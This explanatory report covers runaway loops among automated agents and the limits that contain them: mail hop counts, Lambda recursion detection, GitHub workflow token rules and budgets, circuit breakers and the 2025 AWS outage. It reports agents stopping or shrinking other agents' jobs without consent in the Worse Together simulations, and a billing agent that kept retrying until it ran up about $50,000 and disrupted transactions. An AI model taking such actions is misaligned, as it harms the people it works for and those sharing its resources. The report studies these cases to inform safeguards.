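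Mail servers limit how many times a message can be passed on. Each server that forwards a message adds a line beginning "Received:" to its header, and servers refuse messages with too many of these lines. *Simple Mail Transfer Protocol* (Klensin, 2008), an internet standard for sending mail, describes this method as effective but rarely optimal, and recommends a threshold of at least 100 lines.

A lower limit on the number of "Received" lines in a message stops loops sooner but can also block real mail. *Automatic and Reliable Elimination of E-mail Loops Based on Statistical Analysis* (Solana, Baggiolini and colleagues, 1996) gives 25 as an example of a limit. In *suspected mail loop* (Exim-users, 2023), an administrator described a message from IBM with 29 "Received" lines, all apparently legitimate. A server with a limit of 25 would have refused it.

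Counting these lines can't stop two holiday responders from answering each other, because each reply is a new message with a new header. *Recommendations for Automatic Responses to Electronic Mail* (Moore, 2004) therefore defines an `Auto-Submitted` label, which a responder adds to every reply. A responder doesn't answer messages that carry the label unless its value is "no". Similarly, Claude Code's action doesn't run by default when a bot triggers it.

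The label works only if one responder adds it and the other checks for it. Suppose Ann's responder follows the standard and Ben's ignores it. Ben's automatic replies carry no label, so Ann's responder treats them like messages Ben wrote himself. But Moore also recommends that a holiday responder send the same reply to the same person at most once in seven days. With that rule, Ann's responder answers Ben once and then sends him nothing more for seven days, however many replies Ben's sends.

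An email failure notice that can't be delivered shouldn't trigger another one. Servers send these notices with an empty return address, and the mail standard forbids servers from sending a failure notice about a message that has no return address.

### How mail loops escape

Mail loops still occur, often because a program has removed the count. The network company Cisco names deletion of the "Received" lines as a common cause of runaway loops, and its own mail product lets administrators delete them. In the 1990s, gateways that translated between mail systems also lost these lines, according to Solana and colleagues. Some mail programs also rewrote the empty return address, which made a failure notice look like a message that someone could answer.

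Mail loops are harder to stop when servers keep creating new messages than when one message circulates between them. Axway's *Detecting routing and message loops using EMF*, a support page, describes a mail product that automatically stops a circulating message once it has 100 "Received" lines. If the servers are creating new messages, an administrator has to work out what the messages have in common and write a rule to block them.

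The programmer Daniel Bernstein designed the automatic programs in his mail package, qmail, so that a chain of messages could restart its hop count only twice. His *Tools in the war on mail loops* (1997) describes three kinds of message: normal messages, failure notices, and notices to a local administrator about failure notices that couldn't be delivered. A program that receives a normal message can pass it on with a higher hop count or create a failure notice. A failure notice can lead only to a notice to the administrator, which can't lead to any further notice. Each new kind of message has a new header and a new hop count, but a chain can't return to an earlier kind. With a limit of 100 hops for each kind, a chain has to end within about 300 steps.

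This guarantee holds only among programs that follow the design. Bernstein warned that "any method of preventing mail loops can be subverted by other hosts".

Solana and colleagues wrote a program that a single server could use without help from the others. It looked for pairs of sender and recipient whose messages arrived unusually often and at regular intervals. In one loop, most messages came 17 to 34 seconds apart, whereas the gaps in ordinary mail between two people ranged from 45 seconds to almost seven hours. The program then put a unique tag on a suspicious message and released it. If the tag came back with the same sender and recipient, the message was looping, and the program removed it. Over several months at the University of Geneva, the program stopped several loops that might previously have run for days. But the tag has the same weakness as the other headers, since a responder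 that wrote a new message would leave it out.

### Servers that answer each other's errors

Pan and colleagues found the same gap in some of the internet's basic services. Two servers that answer error messages with error messages of their own can keep replying to each other indefinitely. An attacker can start this "Loop DoS" with a single packet that carries a false sender address, but then can't stop it.

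The time-to-live counter doesn't stop two servers from replying to each other endlessly. Each packet reaches the other server with its counter well above 0, and each reply is a new packet with a full counter. Routers can therefore enforce the limit correctly and never discard a packet from the loop.

The three researchers at CISPA, a German research centre, identified about 296,000 servers that could take part in such loops. To test their predictions, they relayed messages between sampled pairs of servers at a limited rate and counted a loop as confirmed after 25 packets. They confirmed loops in about 70% of pairs for the service that looks up internet addresses (DNS), 85% for a simple file-transfer service (TFTP) and 95% for the service that sets computers' clocks (NTP). CISPA said in *Loop DoS* that it knew of no actual attack of this kind.

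The standards for these three services already prohibit servers from answering errors, and following them would prevent most of the loops. But a server can only follow this rule if it recognises the error. In a local test, a DNS server and a TFTP server formed a loop because each treated the other's error message as a malformed request. Agents from different companies could have the same problem if neither recognises how the other marks its automatic messages.

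Some servers also sent several answers to one packet, usually two to nine and occasionally hundreds. A pair of such servers would have a reproduction number (R) above 1, so the traffic between them would grow until the servers or the network reached capacity.

### How AWS Lambda counts returns

Amazon Web Services (AWS) has built a similar count into Lambda, a service that runs a customer's program, called a function, whenever a chosen event occurs. *Detecting and stopping recursive loops in AWS Lambda functions* (Puthran, Murari and Shrikhande) gives the example of a shop's order system. The function should take each order from one queue and put the result in another, but a wrong setting sends the result back to the first.

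1. A new order enters the queue, which starts the function.
2. The function processes the order and returns it to the same queue. AWS's programming library, which the function uses to send the message, attaches a hidden header with the count.
3. The returned order starts the function again, and the count rises by one. A header containing `Lineage=43e12f0f:5` means that this order has started the function with the code 43e12f0f five times.
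4. After about 16 runs, Lambda refuses to start the function for that order and reports an error. Other triggers can still start the function.

The developer who made the mistake doesn't have to write any code for this, and the function doesn't have to examine the order's history. Lambda also counts only returns to the same function, so an order that passes once through 30 different functions never reaches the limit, whereas a plain hop limit of 16 would stop it.

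AWS's *Use Lambda recursive loop detection to prevent infinite loops* lists the services that pass the count on:

- SQS, which provides queues
- S3, which stores files
- SNS, which distributes notifications
- custom event buses in EventBridge, which route events between programs.

Lambda also detects loops in which functions call each other directly. The feature is on by default, and AWS extended it to all its commercial regions in August 2026 (AWS, 2026). But the function must use a recent enough version of the library, because the library updates the count.

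Lambda can't detect a loop that includes another service, such as the database DynamoDB. A function that changes a database record, and runs again whenever that record changes, could keep running and adding charges until someone noticed. AWS recommends alarms for unusual activity and spending to catch such loops.

When Lambda stops a chain, its email and dashboard alerts can take up to 3.5 hours to arrive, and every new order starts another chain in the meantime. In 3.5 hours, a shop that receives 1,000 orders an hour can run the function about 56,000 times and be left with 3,500 unfinished orders. A separate metric records each stopped chain immediately, so an owner who sets an alarm on it can find out much sooner.

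The limit can also block messages that aren't looping. When a function receives several messages at once, Lambda applies the highest count among them to the whole batch. One order that has looped too many times can therefore hold up new orders in the same batch.

### Why a short chain can still be enormous

A hop limit caps the length of a chain but not the number of events in it. If each event causes two more, a limit of 16 steps allows 131,071 events (1 + 2 + 4 + … + 65,536). A Lambda function that wrote two messages back to its queue on every run could run 65,535 times before the limit stopped the last branch.

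With a limit of k steps, the expected number of events is (Rᵏ⁺¹ − 1)/(R − 1), or k + 1 if R is 1.

| R | Limit of 3 steps | Limit of 8 steps | Limit of 16 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 3.0 | 4.3 | 4.9 |
| 1 | 4 | 9 | 17 |
| 1.2 | 5.4 | 21 | 106 |
| 2 | 15 | 511 | 131,071 |
| 3 | 40 | 9,841 | 64,570,081 |

Limiting a chain to 16 steps is strict for two agents that take turns, but almost useless when each agent triggers three others. Lowering the limit helps, but it also cuts off useful chains. With a limit of 8, a coding agent that needs ten attempts to fix a bug would stop at the eighth, even if each attempt triggered only one more.

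Bernstein called counting hops "a weapon of last resort" for this reason. In his example, a person with three mail accounts wants to read every message in all of them, so they set each account to forward its mail to the other two. With a limit of 50 hops, someone who writes to one account would eventually receive 2⁵⁰ (1,125,899,906,842,624) failure notices.

His remedy was for each account to add its own address to the header, in a line beginning "Delivered-To:", and to refuse any message that already contains that address. If at least two of the three accounts do this, the message produces only a few failure notices. If only one does, the other two keep forwarding to each other until they reach the hop limit, which typically produces a few hundred notices.

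Most agents couldn't follow a rule that forbids an event from returning to the same agent, because useful loops such as testing and fixing require such returns. AWS Lambda's limit is a compromise that allows about 16 returns to the same function.

Another remedy is to limit branching. Internet telephone systems can forward a call to several destinations at once, so a few requests could set off a flood of traffic between servers. *Addressing an Amplification Vulnerability in Session Initiation Protocol (SIP) Forking Proxies* (Sparks et al., 2008) limits how many branches of one request can be active at the same time. A server that forwards the request must divide that limit among the branches.

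Agents could apply the same idea to the total number of events. Suppose a person's message carries an allowance of 100 events. It uses one and divides the other 99 among the events it causes, which do the same with their shares. The chain then can't exceed 100 events, however often it branches. However, a useful branch may run out while another has plenty left. The limit also relies on every agent passing on the correct share.

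### GitHub's rule for its own workflows

GitHub can use the credential behind an event, instead of a count, to limit how far the event spreads. Each job in a workflow receives a temporary access token called `GITHUB_TOKEN`. If the job uses this token to push code, the push doesn't start any workflows, even those set to run on every push. This prevents a workflow started by a person's push from starting another with its own push.

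Suppose the formatter and the restorer both used this token. The developer's push at 9:00 would start both bots, and the formatter would push two-space indentation at 9:01, which would not start either bot again. The old script that needs four spaces could then no longer read the file. The developer's next push would start both bots again, and the restorer would put the four spaces back. The script would fail after every other push. The rule would have prevented 1,439 commits, but it would also have removed the most obvious sign that the two bots were in conflict.

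A GitHub workflow using the default token can still start another through two triggers meant for explicit requests, `workflow_dispatch` and `repository_dispatch`. Two workflows that trigger each other this way could therefore form a loop.

The rule used to stop a workflow's pull requests from starting any tests, so people sometimes merged them untested by accident. GitHub's *Bot-created pull requests can run workflows if approved* (2026) announced in June that when a workflow opens or updates a pull request with its own token, the tests now wait until someone with permission to change the repository approves them. A CI fixer that used this token would need a person's approval for every round. That person might approve a useless tenth attempt, but the loop couldn't continue unattended.

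Owners can remove this protection for convenience. GitHub's coding agent, Copilot, also needs approval by default before its changes can start workflows, but GitHub introduced a setting that lets administrators skip this step (*Optionally skip approval for Copilot coding agent Actions workflows*, 2026). GitHub acknowledges the security risk but notes that waiting for approval slows down testing.

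Owners can also give a workflow a personal access token or, as in the Gemini CLI label loop, the token of a GitHub app. GitHub suggests these tokens to owners who want one workflow to trigger another. Events made with them start other workflows as usual, and tests on pull requests run without approval. Unlike the default token, these tokens don't mark an event as the work of a workflow. If the token is a developer's personal one, the event appears to come from that person and to start a new chain.

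GitHub has a hop limit for chains built with the `workflow_run` trigger, which can start one workflow when another completes. According to GitHub's *Events that trigger workflows*, such a chain can have no more than three levels after the first workflow. If an owner chains six workflows, A to F, only A to D run. If each completion started two workflows, up to 15 could run in total. The limit doesn't stop workflows that trigger each other by pushing code with a personal token.

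### When a language model writes something new

A language-model agent might reply to a comment without reusing any of its words, but this needn't break the chain, because the model doesn't have to pass on the provenance itself. In Lambda, the library attaches the header, so the count survives even if a function completely changes an order. The program that runs an agent could similarly note which event started the run and attach that event's record, with the count increased by one, to everything the agent posts or pushes.

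Recording provenance in the message text would be much less reliable. An agent could be instructed to end each message with a count such as "step 7 of 16", but the model might omit the count, copy it incorrectly or leave it out of a summary. A hostile user could also write "step 1" in a message to reset the count.

Even with a reliable header, an agent can bypass the software that attaches it, for example by using a command line to push code or send an email. The count is also lost if the agent moves a discussion from a chat channel to a repository that has no place to store it. A person who pastes an agent's answer into a new message also resets the count, although this may be reasonable if the person has read the text and decided to send it.

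It can also be unclear what caused a message. Flux, for example, created a scheduled job to check for Ash's messages. If a program treated only the schedule as the cause, it would restart its count at zero on each run, even if Flux then answered the fortieth message in a loop.

The program could instead use the highest count among the messages the agent reads, as Lambda does with a batch. This closes the gap but can also block unrelated replies. Suppose an agent reads the latest 20 messages before each reply, and one of them has reached the limit of 16. The agent then can't post until 20 newer messages have pushed that one out of view, even if a person has just asked it an unrelated question. If every agent in the channel follows the same rule, people may have to write all 20.

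The agent could avoid this by naming the message it is answering. The count would usually be more accurate, but the limit would again depend on the model's judgement. A practical compromise is to use the message's place in a thread, which the platform already records, and to apply the highest count only to runs that a timer starts.

### Agent identifiers and what protocols carry

In 2025, Alan Chan and colleagues proposed identifiers for individual agents as part of a broader infrastructure for AI agents. An identifier would distinguish one running copy of an agent from another and could be linked to information such as certifications. They also proposed ways to connect an agent's actions to the person or company responsible for them.

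This would solve some of the earlier problems. Wikipedia's editors would know whom to contact about an undeclared agent, and Flux could have recognised its own messages by their identifier. A bot could also ignore its own events, even when it used a person's access token.

But an identifier that shows who created an event doesn't show what caused it. To enforce a hop limit, a platform also needs each event to carry the identifier of the event that caused it, or at least a hop count. The platform could then apply a rule like Lambda's to agents and stop a chain that had returned to the same agent too many times.

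Some agent communication software already tracks how tasks pass between agents. Solace's *Agent-to-Agent Protocol* describes messages with a `callDepth` field, which counts how many times agents have passed a task on. Each agent has a limit on this depth. Another field names the agent that delegated the task, so the receiver can check who sent it.

Such a count works only if the software reads it correctly. According to Solace's documentation, the most common bug is reading these fields with the wrong capitalization. A program that looked for `calldepth` would find no count, and if it treated a missing count as zero, the limit would never apply. Bob's first guard against duplicate review requests had the same fault. Refusing messages without a count would be safer, but the program couldn't communicate with agents that don't send one.

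Other software limits the length of a conversation instead of the chain. Nous Research's *A2A (Agent-to-Agent)* documents a default cap of five turns per conversation, meant to stop two agents from answering each other forever. The cap applies to each conversation separately, so two agents could continue by opening a new one. A Microsoft add-on can require every request between agents to include information about how far to trust the sender. This helps keep out unknown senders but doesn't show how many steps led to the request.

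A cap of five turns would have ended the nine-day relay between Ash and Flux almost immediately. However, the agents were talking on Discord, where a message identifies its sender but doesn't include a count of the automated replies that led to it.

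## Limits on rate, spending and running time

A cap on model calls would have ended the relay between Ash and Flux on its first day. Limits on an agent's rate, spending or running time don't require a record of what caused each action, so they also work on loops that pass through timers, people's accounts or unrelated services, where a hop count gets lost. But they also stop useful work that is as fast or as expensive as a loop.

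### One loop under different limits

Suppose two agents are in a loop that starts a new run every 20 seconds, and nobody intervenes.

| Limit | Runs on the first day | Runs in 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4,320 | 129,600 |
| Timeout of 20 minutes per run | 4,320 | 129,600 |
| One run at a time | 4,320 | 129,600 |
| Five runs an hour | 120 | 3,600 |
| 40 runs a day | 40 | 1,200 |
| Delay that doubles after every run | 13 | 17 |
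| 40 runs in total | 40 | 40 |

The limit of five runs an hour prevents 97% of the runs but never ends the loop. A total budget of 40 runs ends it, while a budget of 40 runs a day only pauses it until the next morning. If each run costs 50 cents, the loop costs $64,800 over 30 days without a limit, $1,800 with the hourly limit and $20 with the total budget.

The hourly limit is still worth having alongside the budget. With the budget alone, all 40 runs happen in about 13 minutes, probably before anyone notices. With the hourly limit as well, they take just over seven hours, so someone who checks within the first hour can stop the loop after five runs.

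Neither a timeout nor a concurrency limit, which caps how many runs can happen at once, stops a loop in which each run is short and ends before the next one starts. A timeout helps when a single run gets stuck, and a concurrency limit helps when one run starts several others, because the extra runs have to wait in a queue. However, that queue can keep the agents busy long after someone has fixed the cause.

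Growing delays often limit a loop less than they do in the table, where they are almost as effective as a fixed budget. Programs normally lengthen the delay only after a failure, and every run of the formatter and the restorer succeeds, so their delay would never grow. Many programs also cap the delay. With a maximum of one hour, an agent whose calls always fail makes 31 calls on the first day and 24 on each later day.

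If ten agents fail at the same moment and all wait exactly 20 seconds before retrying, they collide again, so engineers usually add a random amount to each delay. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) reports a similar benefit from randomness in groups of nine language-model agents that had to choose which service to use. Groups whose members each received a different random number used the available capacity better than groups whose members all received the same one.

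A retry budget limits retries to a share of new requests. In the retry storm that Farahbakhsh and colleagues simulated, a 10% budget would have kept the load to 33 requests per step, below the server's capacity of 35, so any queue would have shrunk. But a retry budget also makes some requests fail permanently when one more attempt would have succeeded.

### The software circuit breaker

A software circuit breaker sits between a program and a service it calls, and has three states. Their names come from electrical circuits, so "closed" means calls go through.

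1. While the breaker is **closed**, it passes every call to the service and counts failures.
2. After a set number of failures, say five in a row, it becomes **open** and rejects every call immediately.
3. After a set time, say ten minutes, it becomes **half-open** and lets one trial call through. If that call succeeds, the breaker closes. If it fails, the breaker opens for another ten minutes.

An agent that calls a broken service every 20 seconds would make 4,320 calls a day without a breaker and about 148 with this one. Once the service works again, the agent can use it within about ten minutes, without anyone's help.

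This design suits a broken service better than a loop between agents. A breaker that counts failures would never open for the formatter and the restorer, because their pushes succeed. Their owner could instead set it to open after ten pushes in an hour, but the trial push ten minutes later would also succeed, so the breaker would close and the loop would resume. To stop the loop, the breaker would have to stay open until a person closed it.

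### Caps for one agent and caps for many

A cap on each agent is easy to set, but the total can still be large when many agents share a loop. If a loop passes through 25 agents and each may run 40 times, the loop can produce 1,000 runs without any agent exceeding its cap. If agents can create more agents, each with a new cap, the total may have no limit.

A shared cap does limit the total, but a loop can use up the runs that other agents need. Suppose those 25 agents share a budget of 400 runs a day, and two of them start triggering each other, producing one run every 20 seconds. The budget runs out in a little over two hours, and the other 23 agents can do nothing until the next day. Adding a cap of 40 runs per agent would stop the pair after 80 runs and leave 320 for the rest. A loop through ten or more agents could still use up the whole budget.

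Companies face the same problem with GitHub Copilot, whose licences include a monthly allowance of AI credits that the whole company shares. GitHub's *Cost centers now support AI credit pools* (2026) explains that one department could spend credits that another department's licences had paid for, and introduces a cap to prevent this. GitHub's *Managing AI credits* also recommends a limit for every user, so that nobody can use a disproportionate share. Separate allowances protect each department from the others' loops, but one department may have to stop work while another leaves credits unused.

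### The controls in GitHub Agentic Workflows

GitHub Agentic Workflows, which runs language-model agents inside a repository's workflows, combines most of these limits. GitHub's *Rate Limiting Controls* describes many of them, and *Cost Management* describes the cap on turns. GitHub's draft *AI Credits Specification* (2026) defines the budgets, with one credit worth one US cent.

| Control | Setting | Part of a loop that it cuts |
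|---|---|---|
| The default bot account doesn't trigger workflows | On | The link from one workflow's action to the next trigger |
| Agents can only read, and request actions from a separate job | On | Links through any action the owner hasn't allowed |
| Limits on requested actions | Often one of each type per run | Branching |
| Fixed delays | 10 seconds between agent assignments, 5 between workflow starts | Bursts from one run |
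| Approval by a person | Optional | The link to the next run, until someone approves |
| Concurrency limit | One agent job at a time per AI engine | Parallel runs |
| Timeout | 20 minutes for the agent | One long run |
| `stop-after` | Optional | Every run after a chosen time |
| Cap on turns | Optional | Repeated model calls within a run |
| Rate limit per user | Optional, for example five an hour | The speed of the loop |
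| Budget per run | $10 | Repeated model calls within a run |
| Budget per workflow | $50 in 24 hours | The number of runs in a day |

Blocking the default bot account is the only control that automatically stops most loops at the first step. Owners can bypass it by supplying another token, which leaves the other controls to contain the loop.

The limits on requested actions keep the reproduction number (R) down. GitHub gives the example of a workflow that starts three agents, each of which starts three more, and argues that a maximum of one "ensures linear progression". But a loop with an R of 1 still never ends. The maximum for starting other workflows may also be higher than one. *Rate Limiting Controls* gives a default of one per run, but GitHub's more recent *Safe Outputs* lists three, which would allow the same growth as in the example.

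The fixed delays have little effect at the default settings. They apply only between assignments, so five assignments take about 40 seconds in total, and a run that makes only one has no delay.

Unless the repository's owner changes the setting, the rate limit per user exempts anyone with write access, so it doesn't stop a looping agent that uses a maintainer's personal access token. GitHub's *Maintaining Repos with Agentic Workflows* describes a limit on all runs of a workflow, intended for floods of new issues. This would slow the loop regardless of whose token the agent used, but five junk issues could also use up the workflow's runs for the hour. The same guide describes how GitHub hides text by untrusted authors from agents. This doesn't prevent loops between bots, because GitHub trusts recognised bots such as Dependabot.

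The two budgets are on by default, which matters because few owners expect a loop when they set up a workflow. GitHub checks the daily total before each run, so a workflow that has spent $49.99 can start one more run of up to $10, bringing the total to almost $60. The daily total covers the previous 24 hours, so a loop can resume as its earliest runs drop out of the total. At $50 a day, a loop would cost $1,500 over 30 days.

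According to *Cost Management*, which describes a slightly earlier version, the daily cap applies separately to each user's runs of each workflow. If that is still true, a loop through four workflows under three accounts has 12 separate caps and can spend about $600 a day.

GitHub also skips the daily check for runs that a person starts by hand or with a command, because a cap would block something the person clearly wanted. It also skips the check for runs started through `repository_dispatch`, a trigger that lets one program start a workflow in another repository. The specification's reason is that the workflow sending the request should check its own budget. But if two workflows in different repositories kept starting each other this way, GitHub would never check either one's daily budget, because each sender was itself started by `repository_dispatch`. The first control in the table wouldn't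 stop the loop either, because the default bot account can use this trigger. Each run would still have its $10 cap.

A cap set too close to normal costs can stop healthy runs. For an existing workflow, GitHub suggests using the highest cost among recent runs (the last five in its example) as a conservative limit. If costs vary at random, the next run has a one in six chance of costing more than the previous five, so this cap would stop about one healthy run in six. The owner may well respond by setting the budget to −1, which disables the cap. A cap at several times the highest recent cost would still stop a serious loop.

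*Cost Management* also recommends replacing event triggers with a schedule, so that one run each night handles the whole day's issues. An agent on such a schedule can repeat a loop only once a day, which makes the loop cheap but also hard to notice, as with Mathbot's daily updates on Wikipedia.

### A $50,000 bill in under an hour

A case involving a single agent also shows the value of a spending cap. Churchill's *One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill* (2026) recounts the case, which comes from *AI risk and resilience* (2026), a report by Google's security company Mandiant. A financial company had an agent that corrected anomalies in its accounts and could read and change its billing databases. The problem began without any attack, when the agent came across a corrupted empty value and the tool it used to format the record failed. The agent kept trying to correct the record and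 made more than 15,000 paid calls in under an hour, which led to charges of about $50,000 and disrupted live transactions.

Churchill's details come from a news story, *One runaway AI agent racked up a $50,000 cloud bill* (Pogorelec, 2026), and the company is unnamed, so it's hard to check what the calls were. The figures imply roughly $3.30 per call and more than four calls a second. A model call at that price is unlikely to finish in a quarter of a second, so many calls were probably running at once. If so, a concurrency limit of one call at a time would have cut the cost to about $1,200 in an hour, assuming each call took ten seconds. A $10 budget, like GitHub's default, would have stopped the agent after about three calls.

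Churchill argues that the software should check a spending ceiling before every paid call, and that the agent should stop and ask a person when a tool fails. Both measures would have worked here. Churchill's claim that no amount of adversarial testing would have caught the fault is less convincing, since feeding a program corrupted records is a common test. The company could also have limited the damage by letting the agent only propose corrections. A spending cap reduces the bill, but the agent could have disrupted transactions with its first few calls.

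### The AWS outage of October 2025

On the night of 19 October 2025, two automated processes in Amazon Web Services' Northern Virginia region interfered with each other and cut off access to DynamoDB, a database that many other Amazon services depend on. According to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption*, a program called the Planner regularly produces plans that list the servers the database's internet address should point to. Three copies of a second program, the Enactor, apply these plans independently, so that updates continue if one copy fails.

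1. One Enactor checked that its plan was newer than the one in use. It then ran into unusual delays and had to keep retrying.
2. Meanwhile, the Planner produced many newer plans, and a second Enactor applied one of them.
3. The first Enactor, relying on a check that was now out of date, replaced the newer plan with its old one.
4. The second Enactor began its routine clean-up and deleted the old plan, which was now the one in use.

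At 11:48 p.m. Pacific time, the database's address stopped pointing to any server. The deletion also prevented any Enactor from applying another plan, so engineers had to repair the system by hand. They finished at 2:25 a.m.

So far this was a race condition rather than a feedback loop, because the harmful sequence happened only once. A loop, of the kind called a metastable failure, began when the database came back. The program that manages the physical machines hosting customers' virtual servers has to renew a lease on each machine every few minutes. It couldn't do this while the database was down, and many leases had expired. At 2:25 it began renewing them all, but there were so many that attempts timed out before they could finish, and each timeout added another attempt to the queue.

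AWS had no established procedure for this situation. At 4:14 a.m., after trying several other remedies, engineers limited the rate of incoming work and restarted some of the program's hosts, which emptied their queues. By 5:28 the program had renewed every lease. But under the limit, AWS also turned away customers who wanted new servers, and engineers didn't begin to relax it until 11:23. They restored normal service at 1:50 p.m., more than 11 hours after repairing the database.

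A safety mechanism caused further trouble that morning. AWS's load balancers, which distribute traffic among servers, regularly check whether each server is healthy and remove those that fail. New servers were entering service before their network settings had reached them, so they alternately failed and passed these checks. The extra work slowed the checking system, which caused the load balancers to remove even more capacity. Engineers stopped this at 9:36 a.m. by turning off automatic removal.

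AWS now plans to limit how much capacity a load balancer can remove in such a case, which puts a rate limit on a safety mechanism. It also plans to limit incoming work in one of its systems based on queue length. That could slow a loop of this kind as it forms, before an engineer diagnoses it.

### How limits fail

Spending caps can fail open, as Bob's guard against duplicate review requests did, when the price list can't be loaded. Software calculates the cost of a run by multiplying tokens by prices, so if it substitutes zero for the missing prices, the calculated cost never reaches the cap. GitHub's specification prohibits this and requires the software to use the last valid price list. A later GitHub release made a failed daily budget check a hard stop.

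A shared budget can also have a race condition like the one between the Enactors. Suppose $5 remains and ten agents check the balance at the same moment. Each sees enough for a $4 run, and together they spend $40. To prevent this, the software can reserve $4 for each run before it starts and return whatever the agent doesn't use.

Even a single agent can slightly exceed its spending limit. GitHub's *Set AI credit session limits in Copilot CLI and SDK* (2026) calls the session limit a soft cap, because the cost of a response is known only after it arrives. If a person is present when the session reaches the limit, Copilot asks whether to raise it. An unattended run ends, which is safer for a loop running overnight.

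Owners sometimes mistake a spending alert for a cap. If an agent spends $50,000 an hour, an owner who gets an alert immediately and takes 15 minutes to react loses another $12,500. *Everyone is navigating AI security in real time* (2026) describes a Sydney developer, Isuru Fonseka, who believed he had a $250 spending cap but woke up to charges of about 17,000 Australian dollars. The cause was theft through a compromised access key, not a loop, but a cap that stopped spending at $250 would have limited the loss from either.

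Another program may restart work that a limit has stopped. If a scheduler treats a timeout as a failure and immediately tries again, a 20-minute timeout still allows 72 runs a day, which cost $720 at $10 each. Timeouts kept the loop in the AWS outage going in the same way. A budget avoids this if it covers the whole task instead of each run, because a second attempt can then use only what the first one left.

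Stopping an agent can also leave its work half done. If an agent renaming a function in 200 files reaches its cap after 120, the code no longer builds, the tests fail, and the failure may start a CI fixer with its own budget. GitHub's software warns an agent as it nears the budget for a run, which gives it a chance to finish or undo a step. The software can also hold back one requested action until another has succeeded, but it doesn't reverse earlier actions if a later one fails. An owner can reduce the damage by having the agent work on a separate branch and merge only a finished change.

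### Who should set the limits

An agent's maker can turn limits on by default, which protects owners who never open the settings. But the maker doesn't know how much a task is worth to each owner or which other agents will be in the same environment, so the default limits must be high enough for large ordinary jobs. A maker that also sells model use earns money from a loop, at least until the customer disputes the bill or leaves.

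The user knows what the work is worth and can choose a tighter limit. This works well when the user also pays. Suppose instead that ten departments contribute equally to one budget, and an agent in one of them is likely to waste $1,000 in a loop. Setting up a good limit would cost that department $300 in staff time. The company would save $700, but the department would have no financial reason to act, because it would spend $300 to avoid losing $100 of its own money.

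Billing rules can create that situation by accident. GitHub's *Agentic workflows no longer need a personal access token* (2026) notes that budgets for individual users don't apply when an organisation pays for the runs directly, because GitHub doesn't attribute the cost to a user. Someone in the organisation then has to set a cap on the workflow or on a group's total spending. Bills also leave out some of the harm a loop does. For example, the developer whose workflows caused the Gemini CLI label loop wasn't charged for the time of everyone who received the notifications.

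The platform's operator can see events from all the agents and enforce a limit that none of them can ignore, as Wikipedia did when it blocked an account. When the agents belong to different people, the operator may be the only party able to cap the whole loop. But it knows little about which work is valuable, and a strict limit affects everyone. It also wants to keep its customers, which may be one reason GitHub lets owners turn off both budgets.

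These strengths are reasons for the platform to set a high cap on the total activity of connected agents, with lower limits inside it that whoever pays can adjust. The maker's default should apply to each run until the owner changes it. Raising the platform's cap should require approval from someone who bears the cost.

A cap doesn't determine which agents get to use what remains. Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, tested this in simulations where each agent worked for a different person and all of them depended on one limited resource. They compared these teams with a single coordinating agent that served everyone. In one setting, 4 to 16 researchers' agents shared an overnight token budget too small for all their jobs. The jobs in one scenario needed 288 million tokens, but the budget was 100 million.

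| Who ran the jobs | Claude Opus 5 | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| One coordinator | 64% | 32% |
| A team that could exchange messages | 30% | 12% |
| A team that could not | 7% | 2% |

The percentages compare the value of completed jobs with the best possible result. The budget limited spending in every case, but the teams achieved much less with it. Many agents in larger teams never acted. The share of Sonnet 5 agents that acted fell from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of 16. Larger teams' lower scores were especially associated with tokens spent on unfinished jobs.

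Agents also took capacity from each other. Agents based on GPT and Qwen models stopped or shrank other agents' jobs without consent about four to seven times per simulation, compared with 0.6 times for Sonnet 5 and never for Opus 5. Simulations with such interference usually produced more value than others of the same scenario, so banning it might lower the total, though the people whose jobs were stopped would probably still want the ban. A Claude model judged consent, and the researchers didn't check its judgements against those of people.

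The Claude teams got better results at every size when they had a team lead, an agent that directed the others and had no jobs of its own. In teams of four and eight, a lead told to rank jobs by value outperformed the coordinator. This worked whether the lead alone could start and stop jobs or could only give advice.

In another setting, four agents each had a bug fix to merge before a release, but there was too little CI capacity to merge all four. Teams merged about 80% of the achievable value without help. They reached 97% with a lead, a list of the release manager's priorities and an early decision to drop the last fix. Opus 5 agents did about as well without a lead once they had the list. They needed those priorities, which neither an agent's maker nor the platform would know.

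A platform check worked better when the problem was timing. Personal assistants working on a shared food order or booking often completed it before reading a message with another person's request. The researchers reran simulations in which a team had failed to honour a request.

| Change before the rerun | Requests honoured, Opus 5 | Requests honoured, Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45.5% | 30.3% |
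| Only a lead can complete the order | 47.4% | 29.4% |
| No agent can complete the order with unread messages | 73.1% | 62.3% |

None of these simulations involved a runaway loop, and the researchers designed them so that the agents had to compromise. The simulations are better evidence about sharing a capped resource than about where to set the cap. Paliskara and colleagues also warn that a shared workspace may have no lead. In a public repository, for example, nobody can appoint a lead over every visitor's agent, but the platform can still make an agent read the latest comments before it pushes changes.
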